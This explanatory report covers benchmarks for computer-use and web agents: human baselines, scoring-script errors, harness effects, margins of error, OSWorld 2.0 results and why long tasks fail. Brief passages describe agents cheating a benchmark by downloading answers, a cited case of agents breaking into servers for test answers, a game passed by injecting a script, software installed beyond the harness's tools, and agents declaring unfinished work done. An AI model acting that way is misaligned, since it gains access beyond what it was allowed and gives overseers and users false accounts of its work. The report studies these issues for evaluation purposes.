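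The same model did worse with the other interfaces tested. It completed 57.5% of the tasks with one that offers typed commands for browsing, and only 26.4% with one that saves pages as plain text, because the saved text often omits buttons and form fields. One task required an old article from a news archive. An agent with a competing interface saw a text box and a button without labels, and pressed "load more" until it ran out of turns. The new interface kept the label that identified the box as a search field, so an agent using it searched for the article and found it.

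In a preliminary test of 100 tasks, another of the team's agents, which could read each page as both plain text and an accessibility tree, scored 74.0%. With so few tasks, chance alone could easily move the result by four or five points. The best results on WebArena-Verified are therefore in the high 60s or low 70s, and come from 2026 models that newer ones have since replaced. The usual comparison with the human score of 78.24% is also inexact, because that score comes from the original WebArena tasks.

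### Longer chores on the same sites

Most WebArena tasks involve ordinary browsing. To test more tedious work, Miyai and colleagues at the University of Tokyo wrote 532 new tasks for WebArena's shop, forum, code-sharing and administration sites. Some require the agent to collect a lot of information, such as the review scores of the products in a category. Others involve arithmetic, such as adding up the number of comments on a forum's top 40 posts. Others require the agent to remember something from an earlier page, such as the shop's pricing rules, which it then applies to an order. The instructions specify the exact format of the answer, to avoid some of WebArena's scoring problems.

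Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had similar scores on the older WebArena benchmark when they used the same harness, BrowserGym, but they completed 23.1%, 36.8% and 48.3% of WebChoreArena's tasks. The older GPT-4o fell from 42.8% on WebArena to 6.8% on WebChoreArena, even with the better of the two main harnesses.

People completed 50.2% of the chores, only slightly more than GPT-5. They overlooked instructions and miscounted, which are common mistakes in long, repetitive work. The gap was larger on some types of task. GPT-5 did better than people on the shop's administration pages, by 61.4% to 46.7%, but worse on tasks that involved more than one site, by 35.4% to 57.1%.

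How a harness stores information also affected the results. BrowserGym has the model write down what it needs to remember at every step. Another harness, AgentOccam, relies on summaries unless the model chooses to make a note, and it did worse on tasks that required collecting a lot of information. With AgentOccam, GPT-5 completed 45.1% of the chores overall but only 21.5% of those involving several sites.

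The study probably makes agents look weaker than they are today, for two reasons. First, the researchers tried early task ideas on an agent that used a Claude model and adjusted them after seeing where it struggled. Second, GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the best verified OSWorld score for a single general model has risen by 23 points since that autumn, so current models may well do better than people on these chores too.

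## How the human baselines were taken and how often the scoring is wrong

Computer science students set the human baselines of 72.36% on OSWorld and 78.24% on WebArena. These scores are useful reference points, but other people, or the same students under other conditions, could have scored quite differently. Two audits in 2026 also found that the benchmarks' checking scripts regularly mark correctly completed tasks as failed.

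### Who the people were

*OSWorld* tested all 369 tasks on students with basic computer skills who had never seen the tasks or used the programs. Their median time per task was 112 seconds, but many tasks took 15 minutes or more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the benchmark, suspects that much of the extra time went on learning unfamiliar programs such as GIMP.

For WebArena, Zhou and colleagues had five graduate students do one task from each of 170 templates. The students received much the same instructions as the models and took 110 seconds per task on average. They answered 74.68% of the questions correctly and completed 81.32% of the other tasks, which involved finding a page or changing a site. They also recognised every impossible task.

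About half of the students' failures were slips, such as giving a travel distance when the task asked for a time, leaving out an email address, or filling in only part of a product's details. In the other half, the students strayed further from the task. *OSWorld* doesn't analyse why people failed, and Epoch AI assumes the causes were a mixture of unclear instructions, faulty tasks and low motivation.

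A more careful person could beat either score by avoiding many of these slips. The students also weren't experts in the software, and someone who edits images every day wouldn't have to search for GIMP's menus. But the students did have an advantage over the general public. Some WebArena tasks depend on knowing what a merge request is (a proposal to add code to a shared project), and Zhou and colleagues point out that an average user may not know.

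*OSWorld* reports that its own student testers completed 88% of a sample of 100 WebArena tasks, about ten points more than Zhou and colleagues' group. Chance alone would seldom produce such a large gap with samples of 100 and 170 tasks. An agent that scored 83% would therefore do better than Zhou and colleagues' group but worse than *OSWorld*'s.

*VisualWebArena* (2024), a related benchmark whose tasks involve pictures, reports a similar success rate of 88.7% for seven college students on 230 tasks. Some students gave up after searching for a post for five to ten minutes. On shopping tasks, many didn't look through every page to find the cheapest product. An agent can gain points on such tasks just by being thorough.

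An agent that passes one of these baselines has therefore completed more short tasks than a particular group of students. This doesn't show that it can match an experienced office worker, that it succeeds on the same tasks as people, or that its mistakes are as easy to notice and fix as a missing email address.

### How conditions change the human score

People scored 50.2% on WebChoreArena, which shows how much the type of work matters. Miyai and colleagues used the same sites as WebArena and followed its procedure, with eight students doing one task from each template. They examined the students' errors and concluded that faulty tasks had not caused them.

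The human score is based on only 117 templates, so chance could move it by about nine points in either direction. GPT-5's best result is effectively level with the human score. Human scores for particular types of task are even less certain. For example, people's apparent lead over GPT-5 on tasks involving several sites is based on about 15 tasks.

Time limits can matter even more. *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of long research tasks on the web, assumes that people would score almost 100% without a limit, because people wrote and reviewed the reference answers. Each answer typically took one to two hours. This assumption was not tested, and reference answers can be wrong. One of the paper's examples dates the sinking of the *Lusitania* to 1906, the year of its launch, instead of 1915.

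*VeriWeb* then gave five other people 12 minutes per task, about as long as many of the agents took. These people attempted ten tasks from each of five difficulty levels and finished none. Counting partial progress, they completed 47% of the work at the easiest level and 1% at the hardest. OpenAI's o3, working as a research agent with about the same time, completed 75% at the easiest level and nothing at the hardest. The answers it was scored against came from people who had more time.

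*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) also controls for familiarity with a task, by recording separate "cold" and "warm" attempts by the same person. Each of its 140 tasks has a normal version and one with an added difficulty. Different people did the two versions, so practice on one couldn't help with the other. Four people made 560 attempts in total, none on test sites they had designed. Four more repeated a small share of the work, so that two people's results on the same task could be compared.

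Human baselines get more expensive as tasks get longer. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests agents on gathering information and organising it in Google's office programs, reports no controlled human baseline. It estimates that each of its 110 tasks would take a person about three hours. Paying one person $15 an hour to do each task once would cost about $4,950.

### When the script is wrong

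One Epoch AI researcher inspected every task in the usual 361-task version of OSWorld, and another reviewed a sample. They concluded that about 10% of the tasks had errors serious enough to make them invalid, even after the large repair of July 2025. The maintainers had changed about another 10% of the instructions since that repair, so scores from different months may come from slightly different tests.

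Some of the scripts were too strict. One task is to find hire cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the script also requires both times to be set to noon, which isn't in the instruction. Others were too lenient. In one task, the user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big, and the script accepts any reduction in zoom, even one that makes the sheet unreadable.

Unclear instructions were a more common problem. One task asks the agent to align the first text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. An agent that guesses wrong fails even if it can use the program well. Epoch AI's two researchers disagreed about whether the instruction was clear enough to follow.

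*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such problems affect results, using 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model separately reviewed every run, using the screenshots and the agent's actions. Two groups of people then reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed, plus 30 on which they agreed.

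The benchmarks wrongly failed 15.3% of the runs (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent did the task but the script rejected the result. In another 4.7%, the task was broken. One OSWorld task required the battery level of a VM that had no battery. In a WebArena task, the agent correctly listed the five posts in a forum's top ten that recommended a single book, but was marked as failing.

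The rate of runs wrongly scored as failures was 17.5% for OSWorld, 21.7% for WebArena and zero for WorkArena, a benchmark of business software whose scripts check individual database records. WebArena's figure comes from only 23 runs, so the true rate could be between about 10% and 42%.

These are percentages of failed runs, so their effect on a score depends on how often the agent fails. Claude Fable 5 failed 14% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified. If 17.5% of those failures had been scored wrongly, its corrected score would rise from 86% to about 88%. The students failed 27.6% of the original tasks, and the same correction would raise their score from 72% to 77%. The agent's lead would shrink from about 14 points to 11. The students' score may need a larger correction, because they did the original tasks, while Dong and colleagues took their OSWorld runs from the repaired version.

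As agents improve, broken tasks make up a growing share of their failures, because better agents make fewer real mistakes but still can't complete a broken task. If Epoch AI's estimate still holds, the best verified system's score of 90.2% may already be close to the highest the benchmark allows.

In October 2026, Gan, He and colleagues published *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, a fuller check of a smaller benchmark of 165 tasks selected from WebArena. They ran GPT-5.5 in four settings, and people reviewed every failed run. The reviewers changed a failure to a success only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the task's requirements. The agent's own claim to have finished didn't count.

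This review added 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points to the scores. The script had rejected correct answers because of their format and missed successful changes to a site. In other runs, the agent reached the right result but then stopped in a way the script didn't accept. In each setting, 8% to 11% of the failure verdicts were wrong. Dong and colleagues found a higher rate for WebArena, but their sample was too small to show how much higher.

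The corrections also changed the apparent effect of the step limit on GPT-5.5. The script counted 49 tasks completed with a limit of 15 steps but only 43 with a limit of 25. After review, the totals were 58 and 57, so most of the apparent harm from the longer limit came from scoring errors.

Both audits covered only attempts scored as failures, so neither measures how often scripts pass bad work. Epoch AI's zoom example shows that they sometimes do. Correcting both kinds of error could therefore raise a score by less than these audits suggest, or even lower it.

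### What the final result leaves out

Even when its verdict is correct, final-state scoring usually gives the same zero to an agent that fails on its first action and one that fails just before the end. To measure partial progress, *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 305 new desktop tasks and divides them into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. The agent has to complete the earlier subgoals before it can do the later ones.

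People spent over 5,000 hours labelling the steps in sample runs, and researchers at Nvidia used these labels to test AI judges. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with people 94.1% of the time on whether the agent had completed a subgoal, compared with 95.6% for a second person. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored the new runs. An agent passes a task only if it completes every feasible subgoal, so a single misjudged subgoal can change the result.

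Claude Opus 5 passed 75.7% of the tasks in OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% of those in OSWorld. OSWorld-Pro's tasks use an average of 3.45 programs, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on less common versions of Linux. Because of these differences, the gap doesn't measure how much final-state scoring exaggerates ability.

The subgoals are more informative when two models have similar overall scores. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 74.8% of the tasks, almost the same as Opus 5, but it completed 93.1% of the feasible subgoals and Opus 5 completed 85.6%. This implies that Sol's failed runs left roughly a quarter of the work undone, while Opus 5's left more than half. A person finishing the job would notice the difference, but a score that counts only fully completed tasks doesn't show it.

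Successful runs can also be wasteful. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the task. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 74.4% of the tasks at an average cost of $0.51 each, compared with $9.56 for Sol.

A model can score well on OSWorld despite weak basic skills. MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, scored 75.2% on OSWorld, only eight points below Opus 5, but passed 28.9% of the tasks in OSWorld-Pro. 39% of its clicks made progress towards a subgoal, compared with 89% for Opus 5, and it often missed the button it was trying to click.

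Epoch AI also estimated that an agent could complete about 15% of OSWorld's tasks using only typed commands, and could replace much of the clicking with scripts in another 30%. It saw Claude Sonnet 4 install software for editing spreadsheets with code, even though the harness hadn't provided a tool for running code. A rise in OSWorld scores may therefore come partly from agents getting better at programming.

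At worst, an agent can cheat to get the right result. OSWorld's expected results are public, and an agent with internet access could download them, although Epoch AI knew of no case of this. Wang and colleagues cite a security incident at OpenAI as evidence that strong agents can break into other organisations' servers to get a test's answers.

### The same model in a different harness

A model's score can change by several points without any change to the model. Anthropic revised Claude Mythos Preview's score on OSWorld-Verified from 79.6% to 85.4%, a difference of about 21 tasks. The difference can be much larger on websites. GPT-5.6 Luna's score on WebArena-Verified varied by more than 40 points depending on the interface it used.

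*Agent Alpha* (2026) compares two harnesses for GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, on OSWorld. The model completed 54.29% of the tasks with Agent S3 and 64.27% with Agent Alpha, which explores and evaluates several possible courses of action. The extra searching raised the average time per task from about five minutes to nearly 19.

Agent Alpha completed 56 of the 165 tasks that Agent S3 had failed. Its net gain was only 36 tasks, so it must also have failed about 20 that Agent S3 had completed. Some of these changes probably come from ordinary variation between runs, but a company still can't assume that a better harness will complete every task the old one did.

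The maintainers' list of verified OSWorld scores, which Yutori reproduces, gives the conditions for each result, so scores can be compared more fairly. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in one run with a limit of 100 steps and without an accessibility tree or a tool for running code. A company's own score is hard to compare with this one unless the company publishes the same details.

### How much of a score is chance

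A benchmark contains a small sample of the jobs people do on computers, and another sample of equally difficult tasks would give a somewhat different score. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. For a score of 85% on 361 tasks, the margin is about 3.7 percentage points in either direction.

A score is more uncertain when the benchmark has fewer tasks and when the score is closer to 50%. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has only 108 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the first leading score on it, 20.6%. The table applies the same formula to this and other results.

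| Result | Tasks | Score | Margin of error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on OSWorld | 369 | 72.4% | ±4.6 points | 67.8–76.9% |
| People on WebArena | 170 | 78.2% | ±6.2 points | 72.0–84.4% |
| An agent scoring 85% on OSWorld-Verified | 361 | 85.0% | ±3.7 points | 81.3–88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld-Pro | 305 | 75.7% | ±4.8 points | 70.9–80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | 20.6% | ±7.6 points | 13.0–28.2% |

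In December 2025, Agent S3 beat the human baseline by about one task, a lead far too small to show that it was better than the students. An agent scoring 85% is above the human range. On OSWorld-Pro, six models scored between 74.4% and 77.7%, too close together to rank with confidence.

Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard shows how uncertain small differences are. Claude Opus 5 scored 33.01%, 36.89% and 33.33% at three lower reasoning settings, listed from least to most effort. The drop from 36.89% to 33.33% amounts to about four tasks, so it isn't good evidence that more reasoning made the model worse. At the highest setting, the model scored 44.33%, which is far enough above 20.6% that chance is an unlikely explanation, leaving aside changes between the benchmark's releases.

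Averaging several runs of the same tasks reduces the effect of variation between runs, but the result still depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. Averaging also doesn't fix a faulty scoring script, which will reject the same correct answer every time.

Researchers can compare two agents more precisely by checking which tasks each completed, because both faced the same easy and hard ones. Gan and colleagues did this when they gave GPT-5.5 written guidance on how to approach the tasks. With a limit of 25 steps, its corrected total rose from 57 tasks to 63. The guided agent completed 20 tasks that the unguided one had failed, but failed 14 that the unguided one had completed. If the guidance made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 39% of the time.

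## Tasks that take people hours: OSWorld 2.0

Most OSWorld and WebArena tasks take a person about two minutes, but people also want agents to do jobs that take hours. XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, released *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark of such jobs, on 26 June 2026. It has 108 tasks, and the median one would take a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The best model in the first tests completed 20.6% of them. The best published completion rates have since passed 40%, but the benchmark has also changed, so some of the rise may not reflect better models.

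### What the tasks involve

The tasks include filling in a visa application, editing a video to match an example, and rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing. Research, education and creative production account for over 40% of the tasks. A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks. They learned each field by reading manuals, following tutorials and trying the software, and took ideas from online discussions and their own work. Interviews with people who do these jobs produced good tasks but took too much effort to use widely.

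Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per OSWorld 2.0 task when limited to one call per step, compared with about 30 on the original OSWorld. About 65% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks require at least two programs or web services, and the agent often has to carry information between them.

XLANG Lab built 31 websites for the benchmark, including stand-ins for Gmail, Slack and an online bank. Testers host these sites themselves, as they do with WebArena's. The stand-ins have invented names, such as MailHub and TeamChat, partly so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't go to the real Gmail by mistake. Before each run, the setup fills the sites with records about one user. Names, dates and amounts match across sites unless a conflict is part of the task.

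Some tasks add further difficulties, and a task can have more than one. In ten tasks, emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working and change what it has to do. In six, something moves on the screen between the agent's screenshot and its click. Six have missing or contradictory information, and the agent has to ask the user about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts. In a trial of 20 tasks, people judged all of its answers reasonable.

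The 1.6-hour figure is an estimate. Two annotators gave each task a time range, such as two to five hours, and XLANG Lab combined the midpoints. Two people also completed every task to confirm it was possible, but *OSWorld 2.0* reports no human success rate. An agent's score therefore can't show whether the agent is more reliable than a person.

### An expense claim from start to finish

In one task, the user wants to be reimbursed for attending NeurIPS, an AI research conference, and giving a talk at Stanford University. The receipts are in MailHub, the charges are in the bank account, and some other documents are on the desktop. The employer's reimbursement policy is already open. In a run described by XLANG Lab, the agent took 493 steps across five applications.

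The agent began with the policy, which gives a code for each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare. It then searched the inbox for the conference registration, the flights and two Airbnb receipts. The receipt for four nights in Menlo Park lists $1,846.00 for the room, a $260.61 service fee and $247.38 in tax. The agent had to use the total of $2,353.99.

The form also requires an employee number and a cost centre, which appear in neither the request nor the emails. The user had mentioned an earlier expense report, so the agent opened it and found both. It then filtered the bank records for travel and matched two flights and two stays to their receipts. It prepared the attachments by writing a short program that put screenshots of the evidence into three documents.

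The task also tests whether the agent notices any new email that changes what the claim should include, and whether it raises an inconsistency in the records with the user before submitting.

The agent filled in five expense lines, attached the documents, chose an approver and submitted the claim. The job would have looked finished to a user who saw only the confirmation page. But the agent made a mistake about the location used for the daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. It scored 0.76 out of 1.

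### Binary completion and partial score

Like the original OSWorld, *OSWorld 2.0* uses final-state scoring, but it divides each task into an average of 27 checkpoints. Scripts check most of the results, while a language model judges things like whether an email suits its purpose. The model's judgments account for 11.5% of the total score.

Epoch AI, which tracks the results, defines binary accuracy as the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, with some checkpoints weighted more than others. On a typical task, failing one checkpoint lowers the partial score by about four points, but the whole task then counts as a failure in binary accuracy. The expense claim therefore scores 76% on the partial measure and zero on the binary one.

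In June, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of the tasks but had a partial score of 54.8%. It must have averaged about 43% on the tasks it didn't complete, so much of its partial score came from work that someone would still have had to finish.

Agents with similar partial scores can also differ in how often they finish tasks. Four of the configurations tested in June had partial scores between 48.9% and 49.5%, but their completion rates ranged from 13.0% to 18.5%. The partial score is useful to someone who plans to check and finish the agent's work, but the completion rate matters more for a job that nobody will check.

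Both measures depend on accurate scoring. XLANG Lab had coding agents write tests for the scoring scripts and ran strong computer-use agents to look for loopholes. For example, a script that checks only the stops on a walking route would also accept a driving route. GPT-5.5 labelled the runs of four models, and people verified the labels. The labels still indicated a possible mismatch between the agent's work and the recorded result in 31% to 43% of runs, depending on the model. These possible mismatches are frequent enough to make the exact scores doubtful, though they don't show that the recorded results were wrong.

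### What the models of June 2026 could do

XLANG Lab ran the first tests itself, with a limit of 500 steps per task. The table shows each model's results at its highest tested reasoning setting. The top three models could make several tool calls in each step, and the others could make only one.

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
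| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 |

An attempt by Opus 4.8 cost about $72, equal to 1.6 hours' work by a person paid $45 an hour, and usually left the job incomplete. Including failed attempts, each completed task cost about $350 with Opus 4.8 and about $200 with GPT-5.5.

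Allowing more steps helped some models make progress on tasks but often did little to help them finish. Snorkel AI, a research and data company that supported the project, publishes results for different step limits on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. With one tool call per step, Opus 4.7 completed 4.6% at 150 steps, 13.0% at 300 and 13.9% at 500. Between 300 and 500 steps, its partial score rose from 39.8% to 49.1%, but it completed only about one more task.

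GPT-5.5 gained so little because it usually stopped on its own. According to the labels, step and time limits seriously affected only one of its 108 runs. In 90 runs, it stopped or declared the task done when important work remained or it hadn't checked the result well enough.

Completion also fell sharply as tasks got longer. *OSWorld 2.0* groups the tasks by how long they would take a person:

| Time for a person | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
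|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These groups are small, and GPT-5.5's 24.0% is six tasks out of 25. The zeros don't prove that the longest tasks were impossible for these models, because an agent with a 16% chance of completing each one would still fail all 17 about one time in 20. The breakdown also leaves out Opus 4.8, the best model in the tests. Even so, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both did much worse on tasks longer than about two and a quarter hours than on shorter ones.

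### Scores since June

Under XLANG Lab's rules, scores can be compared only within the same release of the benchmark, because a correction to a task, a website or the scoring can change the results. The first tests used the 24 June release, and the 8 August release changed both tasks and grading. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), the official list did not change between 25 June and 3 September. Most later scores therefore come from the companies that make the models, and those companies use different versions of the test.

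The next table combines results collected by Steel.dev with newer ones from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The "offline" tasks are those that work without internet access. A dash means neither source gives a completion rate.

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Version | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release | XLANG Lab |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | August release | Meta |
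| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release, modified tasks and grading | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2% | August release, offline | Google |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | August release, offline | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 79.5% | OSWorld 2.1, offline | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 81.5% | OSWorld 2.1, offline | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 83.5% | OSWorld 2.1, offline | Anthropic |
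| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 87.2% | OSWorld 2.1, offline | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 89.3% | OSWorld 2.1, offline | Anthropic |

The five scores on OSWorld 2.1 are the easiest to compare, because they come from one table and cover the same tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 scored almost ten points higher than GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic published the table to promote its own model, and the table doesn't include OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, for which neither Steel.dev nor Snorkel AI lists an OSWorld score.

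Fable 5.1's 77.9% can't be compared with Astra's 72.6%, because Anthropic modified the tasks and grading and OpenAI used only the offline tasks. Changes like these can move a score by several points. Anthropic first reported partial scores of 70.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 66.1% for Claude Fable 5. In the results it released with Fable 5.1, which Tabbit reproduces, those scores rose to 75.4% and 72.9%, probably in large part because the test had changed. Astra's score is also about seven points higher on OSWorld 2.1 than on the August release's offline tasks, although different companies published the two figures.

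Google's figure for Gemini 4 Argon has a further advantage because it is the best of three runs, while Anthropic's original figure for Opus 5 was the average of five.

Snorkel AI's list has a similar problem. It gives two completion rates for Opus 5 at the highest reasoning setting, 31.4% and 44.3%, without saying which release of the benchmark either comes from. The higher figure is the best published for any model, but part of its lead over Opus 4.8's 20.6% may come from changes to the benchmark. The lower figure is still 11 points above the June record, which Muse Spark 1.3 and Fable 5.1 also beat in their makers' tests. Agents have clearly improved, but these scores don't show exactly how much.

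The newest models' completion rates are also unclear. Fable 5.2's 89.3% is a partial score, which doesn't guarantee a high completion rate. Simular's agent, Sai, had a partial score of 73.0%, six points above Muse Spark 1.3, but completed only 28.3% of tasks, compared with Muse Spark's 32.0%. Fable 5.2 probably completes more tasks than Fable 5.1, since it scores higher on the same version of the benchmark, but Anthropic's table doesn't include a completion rate for either model.

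Agents have also become faster and cheaper. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on the offline set, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored seven points lower. Simular reports that Sai costs $15.70 per task, less than a quarter of what Opus 4.8 cost in June.

### How the agents failed

XLANG Lab's researchers read runs by the June models and concluded that the agents often failed because they lost track of what the job required, and that few failures came from an inability to click or write code. In one task, an accountant has to add approved purchases to an order form, following rules that a manager has posted in TeamChat. GPT-5.5 used a quick method, editing the spreadsheet's underlying code directly, but it overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones.

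The purchase-order task also shows that agents can miss messages sent while they work. The manager allows an exception for a camera, then raises the hardware spending limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. The agent has to notice each message and correct any rows it has already filled in. Opus 4.7 kept the form's structure intact but missed a late approval to buy Salesforce software.

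In a hotel-booking task that tests timing, a pop-up offering $88 off moves around the screen, and the agent has to close it before choosing the hotel. In the run XLANG Lab illustrates, the agent found the close button in each screenshot, but the pop-up had moved by the time the agent clicked. *OSWorld 2.0* describes some tasks of this kind as impossible for agents that rely on screenshots, but GPT-5.5 completed three of the six. In one of them, a browser game, it got the required score by adding to the page a script that read the picture and pressed the keys, which doesn't show that the agent could react in time by looking and clicking.

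Agents also submitted work without checking the parts that mattered. In the task with the engineering drawing, an agent took 202 steps to build a support bracket in FreeCAD, a design program. It confirmed that the exported file existed, and it viewed the model from the front. The bracket looked plausible, but the main cylinder had the wrong diameter, and the run scored 0.35. Across the models, agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes.

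Agents sometimes found the right information and later lost it. In the expense task, Opus 4.7 collected most of the evidence, but by the time it submitted the claim, it had altered or lost the exact daily allowances and some attachment details. The researchers suggest that agents lose such details because they keep them only in their reasoning or in compressed notes.

Video instructions caused a different problem. In one task, the agent is given a finished video and three raw clips and has to reproduce the edit. The agent couldn't play the video, so it extracted still pictures. These showed which elements appeared but not how long a transition lasted or how fast the text moved.

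Agents were also weak at asking the user for input, although Opus 4.7 did it well in one visa task. The application required proof of $18,000, but the applicant's bank certificate showed only $12,000. Opus completed the nine questionnaires, then stopped before signing and asked for a new certificate. The user supplied one, but Opus noticed that it was stored in a hidden folder and had the same account number and deposit date as the old one, so it asked again. Weaker models submitted the application without the required proof.

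*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that agents are weakest when they have to work out unstated information, track many items, resolve conflicts between sources or keep up with changes. This conclusion rests mainly on reading the runs to see which difficulty stopped the agent, and the scores give it less support. Opus 4.7's partial score was slightly above its overall average on tasks with unstated information (50.4%) and tasks with many items (52.5%). On tasks that required following a tutorial, it scored 43.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 37.5%. Tutorials and video editing may therefore have been at least as hard for these two models as unstated information.

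OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at taking in new requirements without dropping old ones, and at asking questions when the answers could change the result. Both abilities would help with these failures, but OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown of Astra's failures on OSWorld 2.0.

### Easy for people, hard for agents

Tasks that people can do quickly can still be hard for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* counts a task as easy for people if it would take them less than 30 minutes, and as easy for agents if five models' partial scores averaged above 70%. Of the tasks that were easy for people, 11.1% were also easy for agents and 44.4% were hard for them, with average scores below 30%. People can easily close a moving pop-up or see whether a video edit has worked, but agents often couldn't do either reliably.

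Longer tasks were still generally harder. Of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents. A task that takes a person that long is therefore likely to be hard for an agent, but the fact that a person can finish a task quickly is weak evidence that an agent can do it.

The 11.1% is an average over at most 25 tasks, and it includes weak models as well as strong ones. It is also out of date for the best models. Fable 5.2 averaged 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1's offline tasks, so it must have scored above 70% on at least 64% of them. Anthropic's table doesn't show whether those include the quick tasks that the June models failed.

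## Why agents fail more often on longer tasks, and what helps

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, and one uncorrected mistake often causes the whole task to fail. In the simplest model, a task has n steps, and each succeeds with the same probability p regardless of what happened before. The agent then completes the task with probability pⁿ.

Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task on OSWorld 2.0. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete about 4% of tasks that long. At 99.9% per step, it would complete about 73%. To complete half of them, it would need about 99.78%, or one mistake in roughly 460 steps. On the original OSWorld, where a task took about 30 steps, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right would still succeed 74% of the time.

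The formula fits these two benchmarks surprisingly well. Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of OSWorld 2.0's tasks when limited to one call per step. Under the formula, that means about 99.4% of its steps succeeded. An agent that reliable would complete about 83% of 30-step tasks, which falls between the OSWorld-Verified scores of Claude Opus 4.6 (73%) and Claude Fable 5 (86%). Some of this agreement is probably luck, because the formula leaves out a lot.

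Multiplying the success rates of individual steps treats every mistake as fatal, but an agent can often see from the next screenshot that a click has missed. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten of them, its effective failure rate is 0.1% per step, and its chance of completing 318 steps rises from 4% to 73%. Learning to repair mistakes can therefore help as much as making 90% fewer of them, apart from the extra steps that repairs take.

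Steps also differ in difficulty. Wei and colleagues found that failures cluster at a few risky moments, while most steps are routine. If 310 of the 318 steps were certain to succeed and the other eight had a 90% chance each, the agent would complete 43% of its tasks, and adding a hundred routine clicks wouldn't change that. Research on video shows a similar pattern. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the AI evaluation organisation METR reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects the drop is small because a longer video doesn't add many steps to answering the question.

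Finally, one early misreading can ruin the rest of the task. An agent that opens the wrong customer's record may carry out the next 50 steps perfectly and still fail. Wei and colleagues call this silent drift and distinguish it from stalling, in which the agent repeats actions that achieve nothing. Failed runs by two small models took 2.5 and 2.8 times as many steps as successful ones. Some runs are long because the agent is already failing, so comparing short runs with long ones exaggerates the effect of length. Measuring a task's length by how long a person needs to do it avoids this.

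### Time horizons

METR calculates an agent's *time horizon* from how long tasks take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. METR then runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits an S-shaped logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of task length. The agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

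An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It usually finishes them several times faster than the person, so the horizon isn't the length of time the agent can work. The task also has to be a connected piece of work. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Correcting 1,000 unrelated customer records is also a short task repeated, and if every record has to be right, the multiplication formula describes it fairly well.

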